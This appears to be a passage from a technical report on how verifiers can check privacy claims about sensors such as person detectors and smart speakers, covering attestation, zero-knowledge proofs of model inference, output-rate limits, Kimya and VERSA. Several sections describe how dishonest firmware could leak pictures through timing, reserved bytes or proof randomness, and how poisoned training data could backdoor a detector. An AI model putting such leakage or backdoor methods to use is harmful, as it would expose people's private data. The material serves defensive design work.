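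Remote attestation would have filled a gap in Trail of Bits' audit of the Orb, which did not cover the Orbs in the field. A trustworthy attestation report from each Orb would have shown which software it held and when an update had made the audit out of date. Attestation could also have shown Person Sensor customers which firmware they had bought, if the module had supported it.

Thaler and colleagues describe how a certification body could itself link a certificate to devices, by signing a statement that the certificate applies to any device with a serial number in a given range and a given firmware configuration. The verifier's software then applies the certificate only to devices that meet both conditions, so the sensor maker no longer decides alone what counts as approved.

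The argument is strong against a careless integrator, an intruder or a later employee of the sensor maker who tampers with some of the units. It is weaker against a maker that planned the deception and controls the keys, because that maker can make every altered unit report the audited hash. Protection against that maker would require keys from a chip company that the verifier trusts more, and the certification body would have to examine the secure-world code as well as the detector's program.

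An audit can also turn out to be wrong. Thaler and colleagues consider a case where an endorser declares a firmware hash trustworthy and somebody later finds a vulnerability in that firmware. The endorser then issues a new statement that devices with the same hash are not trustworthy. Both statements carry valid signatures, so the draft calls for each to have a validity period. A customer's verification software would report a detector with a known flaw as trustworthy if it still used the old statement.

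## Cryptographic proofs that a stated model gave an output

Unlike an attestation report, a proof of inference doesn't depend on a signing key that the sensor maker may control. The maker publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it, and the device sends a mathematical proof with each result. Anyone can use the proof to check that the committed model gives that result for some picture. If the firmware invented the result or the processor miscalculated, the device would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof, so the verifier doesn't have to trust either.

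### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A maker can create a simple commitment by hashing the weights together with a long random number. Nobody can feasibly find a second model with the same hash, or work back from the hash to the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe commitments that also let the maker prove the values at chosen positions without disclosing the rest. A regulator could examine a model and sign its commitment. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, cite earlier systems that do this so that customers can check that a result came from a certified model.

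A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a public statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a person detector, the statement could be

there exist a picture x and a model M such that M matches the commitment and M(x) = "no person"

The device knows the input x and the model M, while the verifier sees only the commitment, the answer and the proof. The proof keeps x and M secret, but *ZKCache* (2026) points out that the timing and memory use of the proving software can still depend on the model, so someone who observes these on the device could learn something about M.

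The statement being proved has to cover every step from the picture to the output. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), on wireless sensing, gives the example of a decision made by "a registered model under an approved threshold" from a signal recorded within a set period. If the statement left out the threshold or how the picture is shrunk, the firmware could change either and still produce a valid proof.

### Freivalds' check

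Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product much faster than anyone can compute it.

Suppose a device claims that C is the product of A and B, and each matrix has 256 rows and 256 columns. Each of the 256² entries in the product takes 256 multiplications, so recomputing it takes

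256³ = 16,777,216 multiplications

The verifier instead picks a column r of 256 random numbers and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

The verifier multiplies B by r first, then A by the result, and separately C by r. Each of these steps multiplies a matrix by a single column, so the check takes

3 × 256² = 196,608 multiplications

or about 85 times fewer.

If C is correct, the two sides always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = C − AB has a nonzero entry, and the check passes only if Dr = 0. Once every random number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry, exactly one value of the remaining number makes that row of Dr zero. If the verifier draws each number from p possibilities, a wrong product therefore has at most a 1/p chance of passing.

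This argument requires exact arithmetic in which you can divide by any number except zero. Proof systems use a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and results wrap round like the hours on a clock. With p = 2³¹ − 1, the chance of error is less than one in two billion.

The device must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose a wrong C that passes. A detector that cannot receive messages can compute r from a hash of the three matrices, so any change to C changes r unpredictably. But the detector could then try billions of wrong answers in private until one passed, so real systems need a chance of error far below one in two billion.

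### From one product to a whole network

To run Freivalds' check, the verifier needs all three matrices, which would reveal both the weights and the picture. Full proof systems check the calculation against commitments instead. A common method, sumcheck, relies on the fact that each entry of a matrix product is a sum, here of 256 terms. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial g whose values at 0 and 1 should add up to the claimed total. The verifier confirms that they do and picks a random number r. The prover must then show that a sum with half as many terms equals g(r). After eight rounds only one term remains, and the verifier checks it against the commitments. The system links the layers this way, from the network's answer back to its input.

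Other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are not sums of products. The prover handles these by showing that every pair of input and output values appears in a table of permitted pairs. The table needs only 256 rows for eight-bit numbers.

Ordinary models compute with fractions and round the results, but arithmetic in a finite field uses only whole numbers and is exact. Developers therefore quantise each value first, multiplying it by a scale factor and rounding. A larger factor preserves more detail but needs larger tables. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), raising the factor eightfold for one training step of an image classifier increased the proving time from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds.

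Models on microcontrollers usually use eight-bit integers already, so a proof can describe their arithmetic exactly. The wrong answers that Yadav found on the RP2040 would have had no valid proof. An answer altered by a compiler's backdoor would also have none, as long as the statement being proved describes the model before compilation. The verifier still has to check that the model was translated into equations correctly.

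Some proof systems also require a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. If a sensor maker ran the setup alone, others would have to trust it not to keep them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use numbers from a public procedure with more than 75 participants. That procedure is secure if at least one participant was honest. Their design also works with a method that needs no such setup.

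### Time and memory

*TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of machine learning on small devices, cited an overhead of about 5% for recognising handwritten digits and for a speech task, but called proofs for large models "extremely expensive". It covered proofs that a result is correct, whether or not they hide the input. Recent systems that hide the input take much longer than running the model alone, partly because they calculate with numbers of up to about 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate value.

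The best recent results on a phone come from Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues (2025), in *Bionetta*, who tested their own software on an iPhone 14 Pro:

| Network | Proving time | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet5 | 3.55 seconds | 145 megabytes |
| ResNet18 | 13.60 seconds | 700 megabytes |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.96 seconds | 1,700 megabytes |

LeNet5 reads handwritten digits, which is similar to the task with the 5% overhead, and a phone can run it in a tiny fraction of the 3.55 seconds. The MobileNetV2 test apparently used 28-by-28-pixel images, which have about a twelfth of the area that the open-source person detector analyses.

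These times also depend on making the weights public. Multiplying by a published constant adds no equations to the proof, so the proving time depends mainly on the steps that need tables. Zakharov and colleagues estimate that without this shortcut, the proof for ResNet18 would take 270 seconds on their server instead of about 14. Publishing the weights also lets a verifier examine the model, but it does not suit a sensor maker that regards the model as a trade secret.

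Memory is a bigger obstacle than time for a small sensor. Proving even LeNet5 needed over 280 times the working memory of an ESP32-S3. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) explains that many provers store every step of a computation, so their memory use grows with its length. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover designed for limited memory. *ZKTorch* (2025) can prove every model in an industry benchmark for "edge" devices, but its developers ran it on a server with four terabytes of memory.

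Nobody appears to have published how long a microcontroller takes to prove a neural network's output. The closest result is for a much simpler statement on a larger computer. *FORT* (2022), which describes a login system, reports that a Raspberry Pi Zero W took 79 seconds to prove a statement with about 1,680 constraints, the equations that describe the computation. The neural network LeNet5 needed about 260,000 constraints in Zakharov and colleagues' system. The Pi Zero also has about a thousand times the memory of an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. The Pi checked the proof in 0.134 seconds, so a small device could verify proofs even if it couldn't make them.

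Proving is slow on larger computers too. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system, on a machine with 192 processor cores, took 147.7 seconds to prove a language model's calculation, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds the calculation took to run. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered proofs of inference.

A detector could leave the proving to a phone or a server, but it would have to send the picture there because the proof can't be made without it. The detector could also store its pictures and prove only a few results that the verifier selects later. This would save computation but break a promise to delete each picture after use.

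### Auditing a model that stays secret

A sensor maker can avoid the microcontroller's limits if it proves facts about its model on its own servers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a protocol for this called ZKAudit:

1. The maker publishes commitments to its training data.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the data.
3. The maker trains the model, proves that it carried out each step correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
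4. An auditor chooses a function F, and the maker publishes the value of F(data, weights) with a proof.

For a person detector, F could be the difference in miss rates between light-skinned and dark-skinned people in the auditor's photographs. The auditor would learn the difference but not the weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits from the price of computing time on Amazon's cloud:

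| Audit | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a film recommender ranks an item unfairly low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether any picture in a training set resembles a copyrighted one | $108 |
| How recommendations would change if the maker trained the model differently | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the maker has to prove two complete training runs. These costs are small for a company that sells thousands of sensors, though a detector's training set could be much larger than the 1,020 flower pictures in the copyright audit. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds or less.

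ZKAudit also makes it harder for a maker to plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, provided the starting weights come from a public source too. It doesn't protect against poisoned data. A maker could add pictures of people holding a certain card, label them "no person", and truthfully prove that it trained the model on those data. The protocol also reveals the model's architecture.

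*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a company prove that a committed language model reaches a stated score on data the auditor chose, without proving the training steps. A similar proof for a detector could support a claim about its error rate, but it would not show that the units in shops contain the same model. The verifier would need attestation for that, or a proof from each unit.

### What a valid proof leaves open

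A proof of inference, like a proof of execution, is still valid if the model contains a backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues argue that audits before release are not enough, because people often recognise a bad prediction only later. Their system gives customers a receipt that ties a prediction to the model and its training data, so they can request an audit afterwards. But the audit also needs the original input, which a detector that deletes its pictures would no longer have.

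A proof that a result is correct also does not limit what else the firmware does with the picture. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated a similar problem with two attested programs modelled on an Apple service that authenticates photographs. The programs returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per picture, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. A proof that the returned file was correct would have been valid for both programs.

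Dishonest firmware could also hide stolen data in the proof. Provers mix fresh random numbers into each proof to keep it from revealing anything. The firmware could keep drawing new numbers until the first byte of the proof matched a byte of the picture. This would take about 256 attempts on average, and the proof would still be valid. Sending proofs also requires a wider interface. The proofs in Zakharov and colleagues' server tests were 0.88 kilobytes each. Sending one over a single pin at seven bits a second would take about 17 minutes.

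The proof also does not establish where the picture came from. It shows only that the model outputs "no person" for some picture, so the firmware could run the model correctly on a stored picture of an empty room every time, and the lamp would stay dark.

### Signed pictures and the return of the hardware key

A camera chip that signs its pictures would make this substitution harder. The chip holds a private key and signs each picture, along with the time, before other software can change it. The proof then has to show that x has a valid, recent signature, which the verifier can confirm without seeing x.

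An optional iPhone camera mode uses signed capture to help people prove a photograph is real (Apple, 2026). Husain and Nguyen write that the camera sensor generates its own key pair during manufacture and that Apple certifies the public key. According to Apple, the private key never leaves the sensor.

The prototype camera in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) signed a picture of 640 by 480 pixels in less than nine milliseconds. Checking a signature inside a zero-knowledge proof takes much longer. In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a proof for one common type of signature had 163,000 constraints and took a Raspberry Pi about 30 seconds. A design that needs less computation would have the camera chip sign a commitment to the picture. The verifier could then check the signature outside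 the proof, which would only have to show that x matches the commitment.

Either design again relies on a trusted hardware key, which has the same weakness as an attestation key. If the sensor maker controls the key, the maker can sign an invented picture of an empty room. If a separate company makes the chip and certifies its keys, the verifier can rely on that company, instead of the detector's firmware, to establish where the picture came from. As with APEX, a photograph held up to the lens would still fool the detector.

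## Hardware designs that limit what sensor data can leave

A verifier can use attestation reports and proofs to learn which program ran, but that program may still copy a picture somewhere it should not go. Another approach is to build the device so that no program could get a picture out of it. The verifier then needs to know how much information the hardware can send out, but does not need to read the firmware.

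In 2019, three years before the ML sensor proposal, Warden, in *How can we stop smart sensors from spying on us?*, listed four properties that a sealed sensor would need:

- Nobody can rewrite the program or the model once the device exists.
- The device has no radio and exposes no other output.
- The interface is as simple as possible. A person detector might have one pin that changes at most once a second.
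- The device has as little memory as possible, with room for no more than one video frame of 320 by 320 pixels or a few seconds of sound.

Warden also wanted independent testing and certification, and expected determined attackers to defeat some of the protections. The slow pin and the small memory matter most to a verifier who distrusts the sensor maker, because they are supposed to work even if the firmware is malicious.

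### The most an output can carry

Suppose an output has k states that a reader can tell apart, and somebody reads it r times a second. After T seconds the reader has rT readings, which can form k^(rT) different sequences. A message of b bits is one of 2^b possible messages, and each needs its own sequence, so

k^(rT) ≥ 2^b

Taking logarithms gives b ≤ r × T × log₂(k). The output therefore carries at most

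r × log₂(k) bits a second

whatever the firmware does and however cleverly it encodes the message. A pin with two states, read once a second, carries at most one bit a second.

The small greyscale picture in the open-source person detector has 96 × 96 pixels of eight bits each, or 73,728 bits. The time it needs to leave depends on the output:

| Output | Bits a second | Time for one picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
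| One pin, read once a second | 1 | 20.5 hours |
| One byte, read ten times a second | 80 | 15 minutes |
| The Person Sensor's 39-byte message, seven times a second | 2,184 | 34 seconds |
| A standard serial bus at 100 kilobits a second | 100,000 | 0.7 seconds |

These times are for an uncompressed picture. A black-and-white silhouette of 32 by 32 pixels has only 1,024 bits, so it could leave through the slow pin in 17 minutes.

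The pin also controls a lamp, so if the firmware used every reading to send a picture, the lamp would flicker for 20 hours. The firmware could instead hide the picture in small delays. For example, each time the room empties, it could switch the lamp off between 0 and 15 seconds late. With sixteen possible delays, each one carries four bits. If the room empties 20 times a day, sending the picture would take about two and a half years.

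Firmware can hide data more easily in a wider interface. According to the developer guide from Useful Sensors, the first two bytes of the Person Sensor's message are reserved. If the firmware put part of a picture in those bytes of each message, it would send the whole picture in 11 minutes and still report the correct face counts and positions.

The sensor maker cannot read the pin from a distance. To receive the message, it also needs the integrator's help, a security hole in the integrator's software, or a view of the lamp through a window.

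The bound protects pictures far better than conclusions drawn from them. Identifying one person among 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or just under 10, bits. The slow pin can send those in ten seconds, and the lamp can send them by switching off late three times. Slowing the pin further would help little, since even a detector that works as intended reveals when somebody is in the room.

A small memory has the same weakness. Three seconds of ordinary uncompressed speech take about 96 kilobytes. The same space holds 48 seconds of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second, or almost two hours of conversation as text. Memory is also hard to reduce because the chip needs enough to run the model. Whenever the model is idle, the firmware can store pictures in that space.

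The slow pin limits how fast data can leak, but not how much leaks over time. At one bit a second, the firmware could send 427 of the small pictures in a year. With room for only one frame, it could not store a day's pictures to send later, but it could choose when to capture the next picture after sending the last.

### Putting the clock outside the firmware

If the firmware decides how often the pin changes, the limit of once a second depends on trusting the sensor maker. An ordinary microcontroller can switch a pin a million times a second, which is fast enough to send the small picture in less than a tenth of a second without anyone seeing the lamp flicker. The firmware could also keep the pin slow during a test and speed it up later.

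A separate circuit can limit a microcontroller's output pin to one bit per second. A flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, sits between the pin and the outside of the unit. Its own clock triggers it to copy the pin's state once a second. Between ticks its output stays the same, however fast the firmware switches the pin. The firmware cannot speed up the clock because no wire runs from the microcontroller to the clock.

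The flip-flop also keeps k at 2. Without it, the firmware might produce voltages between high and low and so send more than one bit per reading. Because the output changes only on a tick, the exact moment of a change carries no extra information. An examiner can confirm this with a circuit diagram and an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time.

The power wires can also carry a message. The lamp supplies the detector's electricity and can measure how much the detector draws, so the firmware could signal by making the processor work harder. Large capacitors smooth out rapid changes in the current, but they do little against a signal that changes every few minutes.

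### Searching for other exits

A slow output pin doesn't limit what data can leave if the unit also has a hidden radio. The examiner starts by looking up the markings on the chips. Make:'s product listing, *Useful Sensors Person Sensor*, describes the module as having no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The later version uses an ESP32-S3, which has a radio built in, so an examiner who looked only for a separate radio chip would miss it.

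The examiner can next look for an antenna, which may be a short metal track on the circuit board. The examiner can also put the unit in a metal box that blocks outside signals, listen with a radio receiver that covers a wide range of frequencies, and record the current the unit draws. A Wi-Fi transmitter typically needs several hundred milliwatts while it sends, which would be noticeable above the Person Sensor's 150 milliwatts.

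This test can miss a radio that the firmware keeps off until later, or one that uses almost no power. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype microphone that transmits speech on about a microwatt, roughly 150,000 times less than the Person Sensor draws. It uses backscatter, reflecting a radio wave from a nearby transmitter and varying the reflection. A detector that leaked this way would need an antenna, and an accomplice would need a transmitter and a receiver nearby. To look for such a leak, the examiner has to send radio waves at the unit and listen for changes in the reflection.

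Indicator lights could also leak sensor data. The Person Sensor has a green light that comes on when it detects a face. A light of this kind can blink much faster than the eye can follow, and a light sensor across the room could read data encoded in the blinking. The examiner can check for this with a fast light sensor, or cover the light.

To measure the storage, the examiner looks up the capacity of each memory chip. Some memory sits inside the processor's package, and confirming its size may require dissolving the package and photographing the silicon, which destroys the unit. The result applies directly only to that unit, so the examiner needs the same large random sample as an auditor who compares firmware.

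Finding that a part is missing is much stronger evidence than finding that it is inactive, because firmware can later switch on a radio that was silent during the test.

### Kimya and forced forgetting

A slow pin does not suit a voice assistant, which has to send speech to a server after somebody says the wake word. *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (De Vaere and Perrig, 2023) describes Kimya, a system for devices that listen all the time but should record only when triggered. Kimya lets any detection code read audio from the microphone, but erases that audio within a set time unless the device notifies the user.

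Kimya divides the chip's memory into the microphone, two buffers, a scratch area for calculations, and everything else, including the network connection. A small gateway program in the TrustZone-M secure world opens and closes these areas. The application's own code runs in one of four phases:

| Phase | Microphone | Buffer being filled | Other buffer | Scratch area | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
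| Idle | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Acquire | Read | Read and write | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Process | Closed | Read | Read | Read and write | Closed |
| Triggered | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The prototype's maximum lifetime for sound was two seconds. Once every second, the gateway does three things:

1. It erases the buffer that is not being filled.
2. It erases the scratch area.
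3. It directs new sound to the buffer it has just erased.

Suppose somebody says "Hey" just before the gateway switches from its first buffer to its second, and "Kimya" just after. The gateway keeps the first buffer for another second, so the detection code can read both words and recognise the phrase. If the gateway had a single buffer and erased it every second, it would have erased "Hey" before recording "Kimya".

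Malicious detection code cannot save old speech by copying it into the fresh buffer, because in the process phase it can only read the buffers. It can write to the scratch area, but the gateway erases that every second. In the acquire phase, the code can write to the fresh buffer but cannot read the old one or the scratch area. The oldest sound in the protected area is therefore at most one second old just after each erasure and at most two seconds old just before the next. De Vaere and Perrig prove the general result by induction, and it also covers anything derived from the sound, such as a transcript.

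The code could still send a message by varying how long it takes to finish. De Vaere and Perrig calculate that this channel can carry up to log₂(f) bits a second, where f is the processor's speed in cycles a second. At the prototype's 110 megahertz, that is about 27 bits a second. The formula seems to assume one call a second. But the prototype ran its detector 15.6 times a second, which by the same reasoning gives about 355 bits a second, more than enough to send a transcript.

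Kimya closes this channel much as the flip-flop fixes the timing of the pin. The application must state in advance how long each call will last, and the gateway waits until that time is up before returning control. It also clears the processor's registers and instruction cache, and disables the circuit that can copy memory without the processor. The prototype left one route open, in which the detection code could warm the chip through heavy computation and the application could read the built-in thermometer. Such a signal would be slow, and the code has only two seconds to send each piece of speech before the gateway erases it.

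When the detection code reports the wake word, the gateway turns on a light and opens all the memory to the application for five seconds. The application has to request another notification to keep it open longer. The gateway cannot check whether anyone said the wake word, so the user has to notice if the light comes on when nobody has said it.

The Kimya prototype ran on the same model of development board as VECODI, the system for signing a neural network's results. The wake word was "cat", recorded by one of the authors. The detector caught 89 of 100 utterances and raised no false alarm on 100 other words. An identical board without Kimya gave the same results. The protected version was a median of 1.43 milliseconds slower, and its processor was busy 26.8% of the time instead of 24.5%. The protected code took up about 17 kilobytes.

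These overheads are low for a small chip with no added hardware. The security evidence is more limited, consisting of the proof, an analysis of possible leaks and a basic check that reading the microphone without a notification made the chip stop.

Kimya's guarantee depends on the platform vendor, which supplies the hardware and the gateway, but not on the application vendor, which writes the assistant's software. If one company is both, its customers still have to trust it. De Vaere and Perrig argue that an auditor could then focus on a small gateway that many products share. Customers would also need evidence that their own speaker contains the audited gateway, which again requires attestation or physical inspection.

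Kimya would need changes before it could protect a person detector. A person in the room triggers the detector, so the gateway would open the memory, including the pictures, whenever somebody was there to be photographed. The gateway would have to be changed to pass on only the detector's result.

### Software that needs permission to read the sensor

De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-from-Birth*, designed a chip that blocks its own software from the sensor by default. A small added circuit, which they call VERSA, watches which instruction the processor is running and which memory address it is reading. An outside controller, such as a phone or a home gateway, decides which program may read the sensor:

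1. The controller inspects a program and computes a one-time token from the program, a fresh number and a secret key that it shares with the device.
2. The device computes the token again from the program in its memory. If the two match, the circuit unlocks the addresses where the sensor's readings appear.
3. The program runs once, from its first instruction to its last. If anything interrupts it, or if other software tries to read the sensor, the circuit resets the chip.
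4. The program erases its working memory before it ends, and the circuit locks the sensor again.

After a reset, the chip erases its working memory before other software can run. Attestation could report tampering only after it happened, when the sensor readings might already have left the device.

VERSA added 255 look-up tables and 50 registers, two measures of circuit size, to an MSP430, the kind of 16-bit microcontroller the same group had used for APEX. That is about 14% and 7% more than the plain processor. At 10 megahertz, checking the token took 100 to 200 milliseconds for three small programs, including a motion sensor and a thermometer. The device also records each accepted request in flash memory, which typically survives at least 10,000 writes. At one approved run a minute, it would reach that number in a week, so a product would need more durable memory or a way to spread the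 writes across different memory locations.

Whoever holds the secret key decides which programs may read the sensor. If the household's gateway holds it, the sensor maker cannot quietly install a new program that reads the camera. But VERSA does not limit what an approved program does with the readings, so someone still has to inspect each program before approving it. Kimya enforces its two-second limit without such an inspection. VERSA was also built for chips with about 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for most models that analyse pictures.

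A newer design, *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026), hides sensor readings from the software that carries them across the chip. Noori and Shepherd connected an accelerometer, which measures movement, to a dedicated circuit that encrypts every reading. Once trusted firmware has set up the sensor, a switch gives this circuit control of it, and only a reset can reverse that. A special processor instruction later decrypts the reading for the program that uses it.

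The prototype delivered 19,015 readings a second, about 5% more than ordinary software did. Its estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts on a reprogrammable chip, though a purpose-built chip would probably need less. The design stops other software from stealing or faking a reading on the way, but Noori and Shepherd assume that the program that receives the reading is honest, so the design does little for a verifier who distrusts that program.

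### Sealed logs and a visible gap

A device can also log when its sensors were on. Ditio (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) runs beneath a phone's operating system and logs every command that turns the camera or microphone on or off. The secure world encrypts each log and adds a code that exposes any later change. An auditor then uses a formally verified tool to search the logs for forbidden activity. In the paper's example, the host of a confidential meeting wants to check afterwards that nobody's phone was filming.

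Ditio did not noticeably slow the camera or microphone on a Nexus 5 phone, though it raised power use by up to 17% while the camera was running. Its logs grew by 16 kilobytes a minute for the camera and 8 for the microphone. Outsiders cannot reprogram the protected layers of a phone they buy, so the phone used a weaker version that runs inside the operating system and depends on that system being trustworthy. The full design ran on a development board, where it produced 10 megabytes of logs a minute.

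A malicious phone can delete its logs or refuse to hand them over, but the host can treat either as a violation. The auditor still has to trust the phone's manufacturer, the protected layers and the server that holds the keys to the logs. Ditio works for a camera that should have been off, but it does not help with a person detector or a voice assistant. De Vaere and Perrig point out that the log for such a device would show constant sensor use.

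Do and colleagues built the Candid Mic, a microphone that lets people see when it has no power. The microphone sits in the lid of a clamshell case, with light-powered cells in the base. Opening the case exposes the cells to light and connects the wires that run through the hinge. Closing it blocks the light and leaves a visible gap between the wires.

Sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers compared the Candid Mic with a muted Amazon Echo Dot. Fourteen were more confident that the closed Candid Mic could not hear them, one was equally confident in both, and one trusted the Echo more. The median ratings were 5 for the Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo. Participants were slightly less sure that the open Candid Mic would hear them.

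The researchers did not tell the volunteers that the device was partly simulated. The working prototype was too sensitive to light and position for people to handle freely, so a researcher behind a one-way mirror passed their commands to Alexa from a concealed microphone. A battery hidden under opaque material powered the indicator. The researchers also did not tell the volunteers that, according to Amazon, the Echo's mute button disconnects the microphone with a hardware switch.

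The study therefore measured participants' confidence, which the hidden battery shows a maker could easily exploit. One participant said of the disconnected wires that "potentially it could be deception". A visible gap in the wiring helps a verifier only once someone has confirmed that the unit has no other power source and no second microphone.

| Design | What it does | Measured cost | What the verifier still has to trust |
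| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimya | Erases sound after two seconds unless a notification appears | 1.43 milliseconds of delay | The platform vendor, and users to notice false alarms |
| VERSA | Lets only approved programs read the sensor | 255 look-up tables, 100 to 200 milliseconds per check | The controller, the added circuit and the approved program |
| Ditio | Records when sensors were on | Up to 17% more power | The phone's manufacturer, the protected layers and the log server |
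| Candid Mic | Cuts the microphone's power visibly | Slightly less confidence that it hears commands | That no other power source or microphone exists |

### Ignored alarms, updates and cost

Kimya's protection depends on people reacting to a light, so an attacker can evade it by keeping extra recordings too short or too rare to notice. De Vaere and Perrig consider software that keeps recording for ten seconds too long after each command. At 18 commands a day, it would collect three extra minutes of sound, and users would probably take the lingering light for a technical quirk. The software could also listen for the word "password" and start recording as if it had heard the wake word. At the rate of the worst speaker in the television experiment, a household with five hours of speech a day would already see two false alarms a day, and would probably not notice a third.

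A phone that collected the notifications and compared them with what people had said might do better than a person watching a light, but whether people would use it is an open question. Iravantchi, Emami-Naeini and Sample surveyed 114 works in a paper also titled *SoK* (2025). They found that research on privacy-protecting sensors often relies on untested assumptions about what users need, and that research on making privacy usable seldom evaluates whether its proposals are feasible.

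Warden's ban on rewriting firmware rules out repairs and security updates, but the ban is less necessary for a data claim when hardware limits the output. If the unit has no radio and its only output is a flip-flop with its own clock, new firmware can send no more than the old firmware could, provided that updates enter through a connection that cannot carry data out. Kimya also allows the vendor to update its detection code, because the two-second limit applies to any code. A behaviour claim would still need a new test after each update.

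Cost is a serious objection to only some designs. A flip-flop and a clock are among the cheapest electronic parts, and Kimya runs on existing chips. De Vaere and Perrig thought Kimya could probably run on Amazon's third-generation Echo Dot and Google's Nest Mini, although the Echo Dot's sound converters contain small processors that might store audio. They found no documentation showing that Apple's HomePod had the necessary hardware. VERSA and SensorGuard-RV need new chips, which a chip company would design only if it expected enough demand.

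Makers may have little reason to create that demand. Do and colleagues describe a conflict of interest at Google, Meta and Amazon, which benefit from the personal data that such a design would withhold. They suggest that independent companies could make the microphones for speakers without built-in ones. A company that controls a platform can impose hardware rules on others. Amazon, for example, requires products with Alexa to have a hardware control that turns the microphone off. It also requires a status light, but De Vaere and Perrig found no rule that protects the light from the product's own software.

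### The nearest product

None of these prototypes appears to have become a commercial product by December 2026. The discontinued Person Sensor came closest to Warden's list. When it went on sale, Warden reported interest from some television and laptop companies. Neither version had all four properties:

| Property from 2019 | First Person Sensor | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | Maker offered no way to do it | Maker offered no way to do it |
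| No radio | No Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth built into the processor |
| One slow pin | A presence pin and a fast serial bus | A presence pin and a fast serial bus |
| Room for one frame at most | Room for about 20 frames | Room for about five frames in the processor's working memory |

CNX Software lists the first version as having two megabytes of working memory and two megabytes of permanent storage. One greyscale frame of 320 by 320 pixels takes about a tenth of a megabyte.

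An owner of the first version could have come much closer to the 2019 design without the maker's help. By default, the module raises its presence pin whenever it detects a face, without needing instructions over the serial bus. The owner could therefore leave the bus unconnected, cover the green light and run the presence pin through a flip-flop with a one-second clock. The lamp would then receive at most one bit a second through the pin, whatever the firmware sent. Version 2.0 also has a radio, which these changes would leave in place.
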